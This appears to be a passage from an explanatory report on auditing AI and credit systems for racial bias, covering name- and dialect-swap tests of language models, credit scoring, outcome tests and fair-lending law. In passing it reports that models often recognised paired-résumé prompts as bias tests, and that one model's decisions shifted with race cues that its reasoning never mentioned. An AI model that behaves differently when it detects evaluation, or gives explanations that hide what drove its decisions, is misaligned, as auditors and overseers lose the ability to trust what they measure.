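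A high rate of disagreement does not prove that the labels are wrong. In photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. Human annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the lesions may be harder for a model to detect.

The method also needs some accurate labels for training. When Parikh and colleagues shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error, so its predictions no longer differed from the faulty outlines. Arrest records may be closer to this case than to the milder ones, since nobody can identify a portion of them that uneven policing hasn't affected.

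## Tests that change only the signals of race

A signal-swap test gives a system the same application twice, once under a name common among Black Americans and once under a name common among white Americans. If the decision changes, the system responded to the name. The applicant's merits were the same both times, so an auditor can detect unequal treatment without knowing whether the applicant deserved the job. Because the test requires no ground truth, auditors can use it when they distrust arrest records or past hiring decisions.

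Social scientists developed the test to study human decisions and call it a correspondence experiment. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names like Emily or Greg and others with names like Lakisha or Jamal. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap in that experiment as 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives it as 1.6 after adjusting for employer and occupation.

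Detecting gaps this small requires large experiments. If one application in ten gets a callback and a researcher sends 500 under each kind of name, chance can easily produce a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points. With 41,500 under each, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 0.4 points.

### The steps of the test

1. Choose a cue. Researchers usually take names from birth records, voter files or surveys. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used North Carolina's voter file to find the 20 names that most strongly indicated each combination of race and gender.
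2. Hold the rest of the file fixed. This can mean removing details that contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues replaced applicants' colleges and deleted any mention of their ethnic background.
3. Randomize. An employer might notice two identical résumés, so researchers assign names to applications at random and compare the averages. A language model can judge both versions in separate sessions, but the auditor should still draw the names at random, so that no single name determines the result.
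4. Compare the decisions.
5. Compute how large a difference chance could have produced.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give a formula for the comparison between men and women. The version for race is

*gap = average of [h(T(x, white)) − h(T(x, Black))]*

Here *x* is an application, *T(x, white)* is the same application with a white-sounding name, and *h* is the system's score, or 1 for yes and 0 for no.

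Gao and colleagues applied this to 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time, for 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of candidates each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these answers:

| Answers to the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to the white name, no to the Black name | 953 |
| Yes to the Black name, no to the white name | 443 |
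| Same answer to both | 22,628 |

The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with the same answer. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs in the first two rows,

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186*

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each posting. So Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95 percent range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

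### Results for current models

The most careful test of current models found no clear effect of race. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The researchers put 40 names on each of 36 invented profiles, 12 each for hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates at a time.

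The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of them would look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if no model responded to names, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, and no comparison met it. In hiring, candidates with Black names received a yes 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names, with a range from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. The candidates with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher.

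A test can miss a disparity because it is too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by adding known disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated an added difference of 0.5 ranks as 0.48 and one of 0.1 ranks as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller estimate included zero. The test can therefore rule out large effects more confidently than small ones.

Gao and colleagues found small gaps in the opposite direction from the 2023 model's. None of the 13 models released since then significantly favored white names, and seven favored Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, a result that held after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Qwen3.5-397B, which appears in both studies, favored Black names by about 1 point in Gao and colleagues' study. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap in callbacks when they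 pooled it with four other models.

Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates from five older models, including GPT-4o-mini. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models gave higher average estimates to the male versions, but racial differences varied from model to model.

### Why the results disagree

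Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal since 2023 to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspect this later training, because developers use it to correct bias and may overcorrect. But Gao and colleagues' account of the change rests on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5, which has not behaved consistently across studies.

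Gaebler and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 and seven other models on real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application and had the models score how strongly they would recommend hiring the person. Most models, including GPT-3.5, gave moderately higher scores to Black, Hispanic and Asian versions than to white ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out interview transcripts, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

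An, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. According to Keita and colleagues, the study covered about 361,000 résumés and found that the models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An auditor who combined men and women could miss such a result, because higher scores for Black women can offset lower scores for Black men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive racial bias in résumé screening and another that found none.

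Some of the disagreement comes from the applicants used in the test. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is near the cutoff. If a Black-sounding name lowers every score by 1 point out of 100 and the cutoff is 70, the name changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 71. If they make up 1 percent of the pool, the gap in acceptance rates is 1 percentage point. If they make up 5 percent, it is 5 points, even though the penalty is the same. A set of twelve profiles may include few or many borderline applicants.

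Realistic details in a prompt can also produce a racial gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no difference between Black and white names. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points.

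Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they deleted it. Making the large commercial models explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the race or gender cue, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Although these models are now more than a year old, the experiment is a good reason to test a system with the prompt its users will give it.

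The result can reverse depending on how common the names are. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert documents into lists of numbers. They added names to 554 résumés, measured how similar each résumé was to a job description, and selected the most similar 10 percent. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the ratio of white to Black Americans. Résumés with white names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of tests, and those with Black names in 8.6 percent. When they instead chose equally common names, résumés with Black names did significantly better in 51.9 percent of tests, and those with white names in 22.2 percent.

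Both sets of names are reasonable to test. The first is closer to what real applicants would experience, because typical white names are more common. The second separates the effect of race from that of familiarity, and its results suggest that much of the apparent preference for white names was a preference for common ones.

The test's design can also affect the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 ranks, an effect at least as large as any difference they measured between groups. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake that advantage for racial bias.

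Models can also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterward what the request was for, 89 percent of their answers identified it as a test of bias or fairness. But the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may simply mean that the applications were otherwise identical. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, only 2 percent of the answers identified it as a test of bias.

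### Dialect instead of names

Developers have trained language models to avoid obvious prejudice, and a racially distinctive name may be an obvious enough cue for that training to work. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect as a subtler cue. Without mentioning race, they gave models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. In a tweet about bad dreams, for example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real".

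The researchers put each text *t* into a prompt such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", then compared the probability that the model would continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. They tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 2,019 matched pairs of tweets. They also used unmatched tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

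The adjectives that the models associated with African American English resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported about Black people in a 1933 survey, and were more negative on average. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback seems to have changed only the direct answers. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans more positively than the earlier GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly different.

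The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second to death. The figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they do not predict real verdicts, because no court decides cases this way.

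Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and texts containing random errors to test whether the models respond negatively to any nonstandard English, whoever writes it. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against mistakes could adequately explain the stereotypes.

Other researchers have since used dialect to test newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the people who wrote paired tweets, with the two versions shown either separately or together. Showing them together increased the bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. The models answered users' questions about health, salaries and the law, with race signaled by a name,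 dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The study did not repeat the trials or job assignments.

In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, names had little effect on the average answer, but dialect and explicit statements of race often changed it. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant results in opposite directions. An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time. The result for dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations.

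OLMo2-7B, one of the open models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black. Yet dialect raised its average answer by 8 percent in one task and lowered it by 8 percent in another. The model may have been responding to grammar or informality instead of race. Either way, the change affects Black users who write in the dialect but not those who write in standard English.

### What else a name signals

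Names have a similar problem, because they suggest a person's education, income, citizenship and region as well as race. The next table gives invented approval rates for one application under four kinds of name.

| | Suggests a wealthier family | Suggests a poorer family |
|---|---|---|
| Usually white | 60% | 55% |
| Usually Black | 59% | 54% |

An auditor who compares only the white name from a wealthier family with the Black name from a poorer one finds a gap of 6 points and may attribute it all to race. Comparing all four names shows that 5 of the 6 points depend on class. This doesn't excuse the lender, since the wealth implied by a name is not a qualification for a loan. But it does mean that white applicants with names from poorer families lose almost as much as Black applicants with such names, while Black applicants with names from wealthier families lose very little.

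Using many names reduces the influence of any one of them. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group. But even a large sample can't separate the effects of race and class if most of the Black names also suggest poorer families, so the auditor must choose names that vary in class within each racial group. The same applies to region.

A small gap may mean only that the cue was weak, so it also helps to check whether the model can infer race from it. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models for each candidate's race, most answers matched the intended race, usually more than 90 percent of them. Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone and let the models answer "unknown". GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black only 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list of names.

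A model may respond to a cue even when the past decisions it learned from were unbiased. Isley and colleagues studied 1,112 applications to a master's program. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as correct, and trained a model to predict them from the text of the applications. The model scored the same application 0.64 points higher (±0.56) when they made it appear to come from a woman. They suggest that the model had missed some relevant qualification that was more common among women, and used gender as a substitute for it. The bias almost disappeared when they gave the model better information about applicants' past performance.

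### Can race change while all else stays the same?

Many social scientists consider these experiments the gold standard for detecting discrimination, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes. The experiments rest on a causal definition of discrimination that the computer scientist Judea Pearl took from a US court case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, Pearl holds that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same.

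In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this definition is wrong because it treats race as something a researcher can switch in an otherwise identical person. If a Black applicant from a segregated neighborhood had been white but kept the same address, school and family history, she would be an unusual white applicant, and the comparison would ignore much of what race has meant in her life. If those details changed too, the employer would be judging a different application.

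She considers discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. In her view, detecting it requires two things that a measured difference doesn't provide: an account of the social practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can easily change what a decision maker believes about it, for example by changing the name an employer reads. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* attributes this approach to James Greiner and Donald Rubin. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that most researchers who study causation now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate it with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, these experiments could establish or discredit a claim of discrimination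 in court.

The table of four names shows why the equivalence is uncertain. An auditor who wants the pure effect of race would subtract the 5 points that depend on class. But if assumptions about poverty are part of what it means to be seen as Black in the United States, subtracting those points removes some of the effect of race. More experiments cannot determine whether the points should be subtracted.

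Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a bundle of separable elements, according to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*. A researcher can then study the elements that can vary, such as names or dialect, without imagining a person whose whole race has changed. This view fits the evidence from language models better than the idea that race has a single effect, because the direction of the result often depends on the cue. But a test of names measures only the effect of names, and an auditor can't assume that the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole bundle.

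In *Is race a cause?* (2013), the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi defends the common practice of treating race as a cause. He argues that the case against it relies on two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

An auditor of software can avoid most of this dispute. The auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a file, and the effect on the output is a fact about the system, whatever race is. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that calling the effect wrongful takes a further judgment. That judgment is easy for a first name, which has nothing to do with ability, but it can be harder for other cues. For example, when Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni technology group to anonymous résumés, models favored applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with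 Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had chosen colleges of broadly similar standing, but an employer might still consider a college a qualification. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race.

### What a clean result leaves open

A system can ignore names and still treat applicants differently because of features that vary with race. The cost-based model that selected patients for extra care would have passed any test that changed only the patients' names. Changing names also wouldn't reveal a rule that penalizes gaps in employment, even if the rule mostly excludes Black applicants and doesn't predict job performance. To decide whether such a rule is justified, the auditor needs some measure of job performance, which raises the problem of ground truth again.

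Job applications, like X-rays, can reveal race even without obvious cues. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other signs of identity from the real teaching applications. The ratios between the groups' selection rates hardly changed, and a simple program could still predict race quite accurately from the remaining text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that nine open models could detect demographic identity in résumés after identifying details were removed.

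Isley and colleagues derived a formula that shows how much bias a name-swap test can miss. Suppose past reviewers added *b* points to every white applicant's score and subtracted *b* points from every Black applicant's, and a model learned to predict those scores. If the model was otherwise unbiased, a signal-swap test will find

*gap = 2b × (change in the probability of being white that the file implies)*

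In an example with *b* = 1 and equal numbers of Black and white applicants, the addresses, schools and wording in their files imply an average probability of being white of 90 percent for white applicants and 10 percent for Black applicants. Changing the name shifts that probability by only 5 percentage points, because the rest of the file already signals race so strongly. The test finds a gap of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss. But the reviewers' bias creates a gap of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points between the average scores of real white and Black applicants. To detect the other 1.5 points, the auditor would have to change every feature that signals race, or compare real applicants and work out how much of the difference in their scores reflects merit.

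## Credit scoring

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The developers of the FICO score, the best-known one in the United States, train it to predict whether someone will be at least 90 days late on a payment within two years. They work from credit reports, which list debts and missed payments but not race or income. Developers usually put such scores on a logarithmic scale:

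*score = a + b × ln(people who repay ÷ people who default)*

Suppose that at a score of 600, 15 people repay for each one who defaults, and the developer sets *b* so that every 20 points double those odds. At 640 the odds are 60 to 1, and the chance of default is 1.6 percent, compared with 6.3 percent at 600.

Default is recorded more reliably than re-arrest, because lenders record a missed payment whatever the borrower's race, while an arrest depends partly on where police look. But default depends partly on how lenders have treated the borrower, and lenders observe it only for people they lent to.

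### Why people default

The terms of a loan affect whether the borrower repays it. A $20,000 car loan over five years costs about $387 a month at 6 percent interest and $445 at 12 percent. Someone with $400 a month to spare can repay the first loan but not the second. Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied adjustable-rate mortgages whose payments had dropped sharply, and estimated that halving a borrower's payment cuts the risk of falling behind by more than half. A lender that overcharges Black borrowers will therefore cause some of them to default, and those defaults will then seem to justify the higher price.

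Bad luck can also cause defaults. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied homeowners who defaulted while they owed more than their homes were worth, and attributed 70 percent of these defaults entirely to events such as a loss of income and only 6 percent entirely to the size of the debt relative to the home's value. Savings help people keep paying after such an event, and in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey the median white family had $285,000 in wealth, compared with $44,900 for the median Black family. If two equally careful borrowers lose the same job, one may default only because their parents can't lend them three months' payments.

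Whether this makes default a biased label depends on what the label is used for. Default is close to the right outcome for predicting how much money a lender will lose at its current prices, since the loss is the same whatever caused it. It is a worse guide to what the lender should charge, because the price helps cause the default. It is even worse for an employer who reads credit reports to judge who is dependable.

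### Applicants who never got a loan

Because of selective labels, a model trained only on approved borrowers may misjudge everyone else. Many lenders therefore use reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. If a lender approved 80 of 100 applicants with identical files and 4 of the 80 defaulted, reject inference would estimate how many of the 20 declined applicants would have defaulted.

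| Method | Assumption about the 20 declined applicants | Default rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | They are as risky as the approved applicants (5%) | 5% |
| Parceling | They are riskier by a factor the lender picks, here three (15%) | 7% |
| Outside records | They resemble the 10 who borrowed elsewhere, of whom 2 defaulted (20%) | 8% |

Another method, the selection model, uses one equation for approval and another for default, and lets unrecorded factors affect both. To work reliably, it needs a variable that affected an applicant's chance of approval but not the risk of default, such as which employee happened to review the application.

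Without any assumptions, the default rate for the 100 applicants could be from 4 to 24 percent. The statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that reject inference can't be reliable without further information, because data on approved applicants doesn't show how declined applicants differ in ways not recorded in the file.

Choosing between reweighting and parceling makes an audit of racial bias circular, because the lender must already know why its staff declined people, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. If loan officers declined the 20 applicants out of prejudice, reweighting gives the right answer, and parceling adds the officers' prejudice to the training data as extra risk. If the officers had noticed something worrying that they didn't write down, reweighting makes the declined applicants look too safe.

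A lender can get repayment data on the applicants it would normally decline by approving a random sample of them. The lender has to pay for the resulting defaults. The sample also has to include enough people of each race to be informative.

### Noisier scores for thin files

Even when every outcome is known, a score can be less accurate for one group because its members have thin credit files, with few past loans to learn from. In a 2021 paper, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used the credit records of about 50 million Americans and found that scores predicted default about 5 percent less accurately for minority borrowers than for others. They traced most of the difference to the information in the files. A better-fitting model, or one that included race, would have done little to remove it.

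A small loss of accuracy can have a large effect on lending. For example, two groups might each have 50 applicants with a 95 percent chance of repaying and 50 with a 75 percent chance, while the lender loses money on loans with less than a 90 percent chance of repayment. In group A, the lender's files allow it to sort 80 percent of applicants correctly, so the 50 it rates as low-risk include 40 who are and 10 who aren't. They have an average 91 percent chance of repaying, so the lender approves them. In group B, the files contain less information, and the lender sorts only 70 percent correctly. The 50 it rates as low-risk have an average chance of 89 percent, so it approves nobody.

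The scores in this example are calibrated in both groups, so an auditor who checked only calibration would pass them. Lowering the cutoff for group B would produce loans that lose money on average. Better information, such as records of rent payments, would help more. Blattner and Nelson estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gaps in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half.

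### More accurate models and wider gaps

Greater accuracy doesn't always narrow a disparity. Suppose an old model assigns the same 5 percent risk of default to 100 white and 100 Black borrowers. A new model uses the same files but assigns a 3 percent risk to 160 of them and a 13 percent risk to the other 40, so the overall average is still 5 percent. If 12 of the 40 riskier borrowers are white and 28 are Black, the average estimate falls to 4.2 percent for white borrowers and rises to 5.8 percent for Black borrowers. If interest rates follow estimated risk, average rates will now differ by race.

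Fuster and three colleagues looked for this effect in records of about nine million US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013. Their 2022 paper compared a traditional logistic regression with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The random forest predicted default better, but it lowered the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white and Asian borrowers. In a simulated market, lenders' use of the random forest instead of the logistic regression slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan and slightly narrowed the racial gaps in approval, but it widened the gaps in interest rates.

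A flexible model could widen the gap between racial groups in two ways. It might reconstruct race from combinations of other features, or only capture real patterns that a simpler model misses, such as high debt raising the risk of default more for someone with a low credit score. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the second. That makes the wider gap harder to condemn as disguised racial profiling, but it doesn't make the new estimates fair measures of creditworthiness, since both models learned from defaults on loans whose terms already varied, and only from approved applicants.

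### Human and automated decisions on mortgages

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 US lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages, compared with 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo studied how much of such a gap comes from the way lenders treat applicants. Their confidential data on applications from 2018 and 2019 included credit scores and recommendations from government-backed mortgage companies' automated underwriting systems, which don't use race.

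Differences in recorded risk, such as lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the home's value, explained most of the racial gaps. Among applicants with similar files, denial rates were still 1 to 2 percentage points higher for minority applicants than for white applicants. To test whether this remaining gap showed discrimination, the researchers adjusted for everything in their data and found that the race-blind systems still recommended minority applicants less often. Because these systems did not use race, they must have been responding to risk factors missing from the data, which human underwriters could also see. Bhutta and colleagues concluded that unequal treatment plays a smaller role than earlier research had suggested.

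That conclusion concerns only the last step of the process. It treats credit scores and automated recommendations as legitimate, so any part of the gap caused by bias in them counts as explained. The data also leave out people whom a loan officer talked out of applying.

Language models are a newer way to underwrite loans. Donald Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made 6,000 versions with different races and credit scores, then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each one and at what interest rate. The model recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants, who needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

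Bowen and colleagues stated each applicant's race outright, which a lender would not do. Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighborhood instead. They took 8,373 applications in five states from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, replacing the area's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas' relative incomes could differ by no more than 10 percent, and the applicant's own finances stayed the same. Four small models that anyone can download then judged both versions.

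Three of the four models denied the same applications significantly more often when they appeared to come from minority areas rather than white ones. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications when they appeared to come from mostly Hispanic areas and 34.0 percent when they appeared to come from white areas. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap.

But Mistral's reasons for denial still differed, which a test that recorded only approvals and denials would have missed. US lenders choose from nine standard reasons, such as too much debt relative to income. When Mistral denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version, as did the other three models. This matters because applicants use the reasons to learn what to fix before they try again.

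The anti-bias instructions that had worked for Bowen and colleagues did not work reliably for Agarwal and colleagues, who tried three, including one that told the models to ignore neighborhood demographics. Some made the gaps larger, and across the models the instructions widened the racial difference in how often the stated reason was "Other", which an applicant cannot correct or contest.

These gaps probably overstate what a typical applicant would face. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so many were presumably near the cutoff, where a small change can reverse a decision. The prompt also stated the area's minority share as a number, which a lender could easily omit. Omitting the ZIP code would be harder, and a model may have learned to infer the minority share from it.

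### Becker's outcome test

An auditor who suspects that the loan files omit something important can use the outcome test, which examines whether borrowers repaid their loans and doesn't require the auditor to know everything the loan officer knew. The test follows the economist Gary Becker's reasoning that a prejudiced lender gives up profit by turning away good customers. If Black applicants are held to a higher standard, the Black borrowers who barely meet it should default less often than the white borrowers who barely meet theirs.

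Borrowers who barely qualified are hard to identify. James Berkovec and colleagues compared average default rates on government-insured mortgages in the 1990s and found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with similar files. They took this as evidence against widespread discrimination. Critics objected that averages also depend on how many low-risk people each group contains, a problem known as infra-marginality. The next table shows a lender that plainly discriminates.

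| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk of default | 80 | 20 |
| 8% risk | 10 | 50 |
| 14% risk | 10 | 30 |
| Highest risk the lender accepts | 14% | 8% |
| **Average default rate among borrowers** | **3.8%** | **6.3%** |

The lender declines 30 Black applicants whom it would have approved had they been white. Yet its Black borrowers default more often on average, so an auditor who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that it favors them. Among borrowers who were only just approved, 8 percent of Black borrowers and 14 percent of white borrowers default, which correctly indicates that the lender holds Black applicants to a stricter standard.

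Will Dobbie and colleagues isolated marginal borrowers at a British lender of high-cost loans, which assigned applications to its examiners more or less at random. Suppose a strict examiner approves 50 of 100 applicants and 4 of them default, while a lenient one approves 60 of a similar 100 and 6 default. The lenient examiner's 10 extra borrowers account for the 2 extra defaults, so about 20 percent of marginal borrowers default. This assumes that the lenient examiner would also have approved everyone the strict one did.

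Dobbie and colleagues compared immigrants with native-born applicants, and older applicants with younger ones. Marginal immigrant and older borrowers were more profitable in the long run than other marginal borrowers, so the lender had held them to a higher standard. There was no sign of bias on the short-run measure that the company used to evaluate its examiners, who seem to have been doing what the company rewarded.

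The outcome test also assumes that borrowers received the same terms. If Black borrowers pay higher rates, some will default for that reason, and the extra defaults can hide a stricter approval standard for Black applicants.

### Prices and the Ally Bank case

An audit of loan prices can sometimes avoid the question of creditworthiness, when someone other than the lender bears the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that guarantee many US mortgages, charge lenders a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Robert Bartlett and colleagues reasoned that a difference in interest rates between two borrowers in the same cell of that fee schedule can't be compensation for a difference in default risk. They found in a 2022 paper that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other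 borrowers with equivalent risk, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. They estimated that this cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year in total. On the guaranteed loans, the disparities were about as large at online lenders that rely on algorithms as at traditional lenders.

But an interest rate is only part of the price of a mortgage. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. In a separate study of government-insured loans, Bhutta and Hizmo found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but correspondingly fewer points, and that lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points. Minority borrowers may have chosen higher rates only because they had less cash at closing. These findings are a serious objection to treating a gap in rates as a gap in prices, but they do not settle the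 question for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee.

The largest enforcement case to rely on estimated race involved Ally Bank, which financed car loans through dealers. Ally set a minimum rate for each customer based on credit risk, then let the dealer add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. Since the minimum rate already covered the risk, the CFPB and the Justice Department could examine the markups without judging anyone's creditworthiness. Ally had no record of customers' race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG.

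The agencies alleged that Black borrowers paid markups 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers did, with gaps of 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 points for Asian borrowers. In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and $18 million in penalties, without admitting wrongdoing. The agencies said that more than 235,000 borrowers had been overcharged. Because nobody had a list of these borrowers, the payments also had to be based on estimated race, so some of the money could go to white borrowers.

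Because Ally settled, no court ruled on whether the estimates were good enough. A 2014 study commissioned by the lending industry concluded that BISG had exaggerated the disparities in auto lending. Random errors would have made the disparities look smaller, but errors correlated with wealth can make them look larger. With no record of race for Ally's borrowers, neither side could show which kind of error had the greater effect.

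A second dispute, over whether a bank is responsible for racial gaps that arise across dealers, would have remained even with perfect data on race. For example, one dealer might add 1 point to every loan and another 2 points. If 80 of 100 white borrowers and 40 of 100 Black borrowers go to the cheaper dealer, the average markup in the bank's portfolio is 1.2 points for white borrowers and 1.6 for Black borrowers, although each dealer charges everyone the same markup. Whether the bank is liable for this gap depends on whether the law covers disparate impact. In 2018 Congress voided the CFPB's guidance on dealer markups, and in 2026 the bureau rejected the legal theory behind that guidance.

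### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Until this year, Regulation B's official commentary allowed for disparate-impact claims under the name "effects test". To defend a practice with unequal effects, a lender had to show that it served a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well. This gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models. On April 22, the CFPB issued a rule that deleted the test and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it.

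The bureau's main argument compares the wording of two laws. The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015 largely because that phrase refers to consequences. The credit law forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, which the bureau reads as referring to motive.

Opponents answered that the section of the Fair Housing Act covering home loans also has no language about consequences, yet the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it. The bureau replied that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. The bureau found no similar sign in the credit law. Opponents cited a provision that makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation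 was intentional, but the bureau thinks this may refer only to degrees of intent.

The legislative history supports the opponents more clearly. When Congress added race to the credit law in 1976, a Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited the *Griggs* employment case. The Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the next year, based on such reports. The bureau answers that committee reports are not law. It also discounts the two federal appeals court decisions that accepted disparate-impact claims in credit, arguing that neither analyzed the statute's text. One of those decisions was later vacated for other reasons.

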